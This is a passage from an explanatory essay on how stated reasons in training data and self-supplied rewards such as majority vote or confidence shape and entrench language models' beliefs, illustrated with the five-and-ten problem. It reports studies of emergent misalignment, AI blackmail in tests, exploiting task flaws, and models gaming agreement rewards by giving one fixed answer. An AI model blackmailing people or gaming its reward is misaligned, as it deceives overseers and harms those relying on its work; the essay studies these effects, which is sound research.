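The assistant's text was identical in both datasets, so the user's stated purpose must have caused the difference. On ordinary questions, this purpose nearly eliminated the misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a result from Anthropic's production training, where telling a model that exploiting flaws in its tasks was acceptable reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

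But the model had apparently linked the wording of the training requests with bad behaviour, regardless of what the wording meant. The class-material prompt stated that the answer would *not* intentionally contain errors, the opposite of what users had requested in training, yet it still raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.2% to 8.0%. The effect varied by model. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with this prompt.

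### Tone, topic and character

Models trained on different reasons may later make different choices without using those reasons to choose. The reasons may instead have affected the choices by changing the tone or subject of the training text, or by leading the model to imitate a particular character.

Tone can't explain the results for insecure code, because the assistant's responses were the same. It could explain some of the improvement at Anthropic, where researchers generated new responses for each instruction. Those responses may have been calmer or more cautious, and a model could learn that manner without learning any ethical principle. The answers had the same tone with and without traces, but the traces added their own tone.

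The topic of the reasoning traces could plausibly explain the result of the cheating experiment. The model may have learned to mention tests more often, which could make special-casing more likely regardless of what the traces concluded about it. Repeating the experiment with traces that discuss tests but reject cheating would help settle this.

At Anthropic, topic seems to matter less. Kutasov and colleagues made another dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In the tests, the model itself faces the dilemma and can act on it. Yet three million tokens of advice improved the model as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model more closely. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, about nineteen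 times as high as with it. The dilemmas were the same, so their subject alone can't have produced the improvement. However, rewriting may have changed the advice and its tone as well as the reasons.

Imitation of a character is the hardest explanation to rule out. A model that reads thousands of thoughtful refusals might learn what kind of assistant writes them and then act like it. Several results support this. In one Anthropic test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. A large set of these stories, combined with documents about Anthropic's principles, reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the stories also described the characters' reasons, so they don't separate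 the effect of character from the effect of reasoning either.

The insecure-code results fit this explanation too. An assistant that secretly adds flaws to a customer's program is probably malicious, while one that writes the same flaws for a security course is probably helpful. The stated purpose may matter mainly because it affects which of these assistants the model learns to imitate.

A reason can be part of a character. Someone who refuses to lie because lying is wrong will probably refuse to steal as well. But the loop requires a reason for or against a particular option to affect later choices about that option. The travel experiment would test this better, because a person who cares about price and one who cares about pollution can be equally kind and honest. A false factual reason, such as the earlier claim that a software library is slow, would make an even better test. If a model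 learned this claim and then avoided the library in new programs, it would probably not be imitating a character, because the claim reveals almost nothing about the person who makes it.

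## When a belief about the option not taken is never tested

A coding model that has learned to call one of two libraries slow may keep avoiding that library, depending on what training reveals about it. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the $5 because of a false belief about the $10 bill. Taking the $5 then makes the belief true or leaves it untested, and further thought doesn't help. A language model could hold and act on such a belief under any kind of training. But the source of the reward mostly determines whether the model's choice keeps the belief from being tested and whether more effort would expose the mistake. The reward may come from the result of the chosen option, an answer key, or the model itself.

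### Sixteen chances to take the $10

Suppose we use reinforcement learning to train a model to choose between the two bills, and its reward is the money it takes. In 99% of its responses, the model writes "the ten is worthless" and takes the $5. In the other 1%, it leaves out the claim and takes the $10, so the false claim decides the choice.

Most methods credit a response by how far its reward exceeds its group's average. In a group of sixteen, the chance that no response takes the $10 is 0.99^16, or about 85%. Every response then earns $5, which is also the average, so none gets any credit. The model doesn't change, so the false claim isn't corrected.

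Groups like this are common. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) sampled sixteen responses to each of 256 mathematics questions. For 92 of the questions, the responses were either all correct or all wrong.

The remaining 15% of groups include at least one response that takes the $10, and usually exactly one. With exactly one, the average reward is $5.31, so the $10 response scores $4.69 above average and each $5 response scores $0.31 below. Training makes taking the $10 more likely and the false claim less likely. The next group is then more likely to include a $10 response, so the correction speeds up.

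The claim lasts longer when the model rarely takes the alternative. If the model takes the $10 once in 10,000 responses, about one group in 625 includes a $10 response. If it takes the $10 once in a million responses, about one group in 62,500 does, and training may end before such a group appears. But if the developer makes the model take the $10 in a tenth of its responses, 81% of groups include it.

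More exploration therefore ends the language model's problem. More time doesn't help the agent that searches for proofs, because it makes that agent more likely to find the spurious proof. Taking the $5 then makes the proven sentence true. The language model's claim stays false however often the model acts on it, because the bill is still worth $10.

Ordinary sampling is a weak form of exploration, though, because the model tries an option least often when it is most sure the option is bad. *Embedded Agency* suggests the opposite rule, under which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one.

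A few tries can also mislead. Suppose a model has had little practice with the second library, and only a tenth of its programs that use it work, compared with nine tenths of those that use the first. Exploration gives the second library a low score, and training makes the model choose it even less often. The model never becomes good at using the library, even if the library is excellent. So the belief that the second library gives worse results becomes true for this model, much as buying a yearly pass made the bus cheaper for the commuter.

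A reward can also correct the model's choice while leaving a false claim in its reasoning. If a model writes that the $10 is worthless but takes it anyway, the standard methods give the whole response credit, including the false sentence. The model may learn to take the $10 while still writing that it is worthless.

### Beliefs that fit everything observed

A false belief about an untried option can persist because nothing that happens contradicts it. Economists call a situation that allows this a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993. Each player makes the best choice given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything the player observes, but they may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, players' beliefs about each other's strategies must be right even for situations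 that never arise.

For a single agent choosing between two bills, the definition has two conditions:

1. Given what the agent believes, the $5 is at least as good as the $10.
2. The agent is right about what happens when it takes the $5.

A model that always takes the $5 because it thinks the $10 is worthless meets both conditions. If it takes the $10 in 1% of its responses, it no longer meets both, because some of its results contradict its belief. It can still behave for a while as if it were in such an equilibrium, since most groups contain none of those results.

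The idea of an untested belief about the option not taken fits the betting market, which cancels a wrong bet on the $10 whenever the agent takes the $5. It fits the proof-based agent less well, because that agent's trouble comes from reasoning about its own program and would arise even if the agent had never made a choice before.

### A rule that requires a test

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard of rationality that rules out this kind of neglect. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The standard has two requirements:

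1. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must either accept the promise or have evidence against it. It gets that evidence by following the hypothesis's recommendation in some rounds, which form its test set.

The evidence is the hypothesis's record:

record = sum over the test rounds of (reward received − reward promised)

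An agent may go on rejecting a hypothesis forever only if this record falls without limit.

The standard excludes the false belief in the case of the two bills, with $10 counted as 1 and $5 as 0.5. Suppose the agent always takes the $5 and correctly estimates 0.5, while a hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises 1. That promise exceeds the agent's estimate in every round, so the agent has to test the hypothesis. Each test yields exactly the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent has no grounds to keep rejecting it. After some point, the agent's estimate must therefore always be at least 1. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must take the $10 in nearly every round. If the $10 were worthless, each test would lower the record by 1, and the agent would have good reason to reject the hypothesis.

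Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent. The hypotheses bid in an auction, and the agent follows the winner's recommendation. The winner pays what it promised and receives the actual reward, so it loses money if the reward is less than it promised. In the betting market, by contrast, one rich trader could keep setting the prices because its false bet never cost it anything. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, but each one keeps receiving a small allowance that adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so even a hypothesis that starts with nothing can eventually afford to win a round.

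The theory doesn't define rewards for options the agent didn't take, and it doesn't require random exploration. This is useful in one of its examples, where the first option always gives a reward of 0.5 and the second gives 1 only if the agent's program chooses the first. The second option looks better to an outside observer, but it gives 0 whenever the agent takes it. An agent that meets the theory's standard learns to take the first option.

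The guarantees apply only in the long run, so the agent can make any finite number of bad choices first. Ordinary language model training has no such requirement. When a model writes that an option is worthless, the standard procedure includes no step for finding and testing a competing claim.

### What an answer key adds

An answer key that serves only to grade responses leaves the same gap. Suppose the key lists the $10 as correct, so that taking it earns 1 and taking the $5 earns 0. If all sixteen responses take the $5, they all earn 0, and the model again learns nothing. Let p be the probability that the model takes the $10. On average, the policy gradient pushes towards the $10 by

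∇p = p · ∇ log p

while fine-tuning on the correct answer pushes by ∇ log p. When p is 0.01, the average push from the reward is a hundredth as strong. When p is 0.0001, it is a ten-thousandth as strong. The reward is therefore weakest where the model most needs correction.

Rationalization closes this gap because STaR's hint makes the model argue for an option it would not have chosen. The developer then trains the model on that argument, however unlikely the model was to write it without the hint. In the example, the model must explain why someone should take the $10, so its training data no longer consists only of responses that dismiss that option.

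So the same step that puts after-the-fact justifications into the training data also supplies feedback about the neglected option. The new argument may be poor. For example, the model might write that ten is a rounder number than five, and the correctness filter would accept this. But a bad argument for the better option doesn't preserve the old belief that the option is worthless. Any error it introduces will also be tested on other questions, where following it may lead to answers that contradict the key.

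This works only if the answer key covers the comparison between the option taken and the one not taken. In the library example, the tests contain no information about the second library. A developer could add it by running versions of the same program with both libraries and recording which is faster. Without that comparison, even perfect checking of every program would not correct the false claim.

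### Answers chosen by majority vote

Some methods have no answer key and compute the reward from the model's own responses. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a well-known one, test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, and the model trains on 32 of the responses. The method doesn't use the correct answers, so the model can train on the test questions themselves.

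The method often works very well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, though it fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) found an average gain of 20.4 points from majority-vote training across 42 pairings of models and tests.

But majority voting is also the closest parallel to the five-and-ten problem. The table shows how three sources of reward would treat a group in which fifteen responses take the $5 and one takes the $10.

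| Source of the reward | Reward for taking the $5 | Reward for taking the $10 | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | 5 | 10 | $10 becomes more likely |
| Answer key | 0 | 1 | $10 becomes more likely |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | $10 becomes less likely |

A rare attempt at the $10 starts to correct the false belief under the first two rewards, but strengthens it under majority voting. Majority voting rewards an answer only for matching the model's usual choice, which is the $5, so taking the $5 earns the full reward.

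Extra samples don't help either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error. The sampled vote may differ from the answer the model would give most often in an unlimited sample, or that most common answer may itself be wrong. For questions with two possible answers, let ρ be the chance that a response is right and m the number of responses. Then

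chance that the sample misses the model's usual answer ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

Larger samples reduce this error rapidly, but they can't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model takes the $10 in 40% of its responses, a vote among 15 of them chooses the $5 about 79% of the time, and a vote among 65 about 95% of the time. Taking more samples makes the mistake more likely, as a longer search does for the agent looking for proofs. Wang and colleagues point out that, without outside information, there is generally no way to tell a confident wrong majority from a confident right one.

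He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that the process feeds on itself. (Their title refers to reinforcement learning whose reward needs no human-provided answers.) Suppose the majority answer has probability p, and let β set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. If each round of training reached its best possible result, the new probability p′ would satisfy

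p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates are smaller, but if the majority answer stays the same and each update raises its probability, the model ends up giving that answer every time, whether it is right or wrong.

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence. Its usual answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model mainly became surer of the answer it already favoured.

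### When a wrong majority takes over

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems during majority-vote training. Some problems that the model could initially solve got worse, while very few went from unsolvable to solved. On MATH-500, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned |
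|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Average accuracy rose for all three models. Most of the gain came from problems where the majority vote was already right. On these, training taught the model to give that answer in a single attempt. Qwen3-4B had many such problems, so it gained a lot and lost almost nothing.

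Lin and colleagues looked at problems where the Llama model ended up worse or stayed wrong throughout. On these problems, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training, but almost never by the final third. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the correct one rarely won again. This resembles a self-protecting belief because the better answer was available at first, but training removed the attempts that might have restored it.

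One of their remedies gives a small reward to answers that win at least a quarter of the votes while the majority is still changing. Another often skips training on problems where the vote was once contested but has since settled. A third reduces the reward when the majority is unstable. Together, the three raised the Llama model's average score on four tests from 24.1% to 29.2%. They keep the model uncertain for longer, but they can't identify the correct answer.

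### Why many wrong votes do little harm

The comparison with the two bills makes majority voting look worse than it often is, partly because mathematics problems have many possible answers. Zuo and colleagues found that the initial vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on only 37% of the AIME problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were scattered, so even when the vote produced a wrong label, most wrong responses didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It can't happen with only two options, because a wrong vote then rewards every response that takes the worse option and penalizes every response that takes the better one.

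Training on many problems at once also helps. The same parameters produce the responses to all of them, so a useful change learned from one problem can improve the response to another. In the first training batch that Wilson and colleagues examined, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined majority-vote update still moved the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them. In the groups of 64 or more problems they measured, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

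The repair extended to problems outside the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult MATH-500 problems. After twenty steps, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. He and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained on six problems separately. The response with the highest reward was mostly wrong on these problems, yet the model learned to solve two others.

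These findings can be reconciled with the lasting damage that Lin and colleagues observed. Their models trained repeatedly on a small set of problems, while the model in the twenty-step run trained on a large and varied set. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect errors to accumulate when training repeats the same problems.

Varied problems help only if their errors point in different directions. To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed about a fifth of the correct rewards and compared the update with the one produced by the answer key. A score of 1 means the two updates have the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Random reversals gave about 1, but reversals that followed a shared rule based on response length gave 0.29. When the rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the score was −0.13, so training moved slightly away from the correct direction.

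A false claim about a library would probably act more like the shared rule. It could affect every program that could use the library, so the errors would add up instead of cancelling. The favourable results for mathematics are therefore only limited reassurance about general false beliefs. Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of updates in five models from two families, but their training runs were short and used a single Qwen model. They note that Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

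### Agreement without a false belief

Longer training can fail for reasons largely unrelated to the five-and-ten problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems, rewarding each response for matching the model's own majority answer. Accuracy initially rose about as fast as with an answer key and peaked after 400 to 600 steps. It then fell sharply while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earned the maximum reward because all its responses matched.

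*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clearer example of answers that don't follow from the reasoning. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, a model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the correct formula. Both answers earned full reward because every response in each group agreed on 0.

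This answer is self-confirming, but it doesn't come from a false belief in the written reasoning. The reasoning supports the right answer, and the model doesn't use it. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, the agent would take the $10 if it didn't believe the proof.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. The developer can stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of questions with known answers. Training also stayed stable when the labels came from a fixed copy of the original model, and when only the easiest third of the problems were used. When they trained on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy didn't collapse. The model soon gave the same answer every time it attempted a given problem, so all the rewards were equal and learning stopped.

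He et al. saw a rise followed by a fall with all the self-supplied rewards they tested, and nearly every setting eventually declined. Even their most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They consider checks outside the model, such as running code, more promising for long training. But an outside check helps with a false belief about an untaken option only if it also tests that option.

### Rewards for confidence

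Training can also reward a model for its own confidence, without comparing answers. One measure of confidence, self-certainty, is high when the model's next-token probabilities are far from uniform, meaning it strongly favours some tokens over others. If the model is confident when it reasons towards rejecting the $10 but uncertain when it reasons towards taking it, this reward favours rejecting it. As with majority voting, trying the other option doesn't correct the model's belief, because the reward doesn't depend on the actual payoff.

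Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* that training on average self-certainty first improved accuracy, then reduced it. In runs with two small models, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out math problems fell to zero.

A more selective reward lasted longer. It compares responses at several levels of certainty and rewards a response only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. It also skips groups in which all the rewards are equal. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score across twelve tests rose from 24.0% to 39.2%, compared with 34.5% for the best version trained on plain self-certainty. The selective reward still gives no way to tell when a confident answer is wrong.

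Other confidence measures fail sooner. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) tested a reward for low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token. After a few updates, a small model wrote the same character in response to every question. Training on self-certainty did not cause this collapse in the same test.

### Learning from unverified solutions

In self-distillation, the teacher might pass on mistakes from an unchecked solution. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, using correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, both written by a larger model. On text-only mathematics, students gained 1.95 points with either kind. On problems with images, they gained 3.7 points with correct solutions and 3.0 with incorrect ones.

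Fine-tuning directly on the solutions was riskier than self-distillation. On image problems that the larger model could solve and the student originally couldn't, fine-tuning added 5.3 points with correct solutions and 2.1 with incorrect ones. Self-distillation added 11.8 points with correct solutions and 11.1 with incorrect ones.

The difference comes from which text the model learns to write. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole solution, including any mistakes. In self-distillation, the student writes its own response, and the solution only changes the teacher's guidance. That guidance was very similar for correct and incorrect solutions, and differed most near the end of the response. But 69% of responses reached the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer, so the final answer had little chance to matter.

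These results suggest that self-distillation is less likely than direct fine-tuning to teach a false reason from a wrong solution. They don't cover a model learning from its own wrong solutions to problems it can't solve, which is the situation closest to the five-and-ten problem. When Radevski and colleagues tried self-distillation with the model's own solutions, they used only correct ones. The incorrect solutions they used came from problems that the larger model had also solved at least once, so many were probably close to correct.
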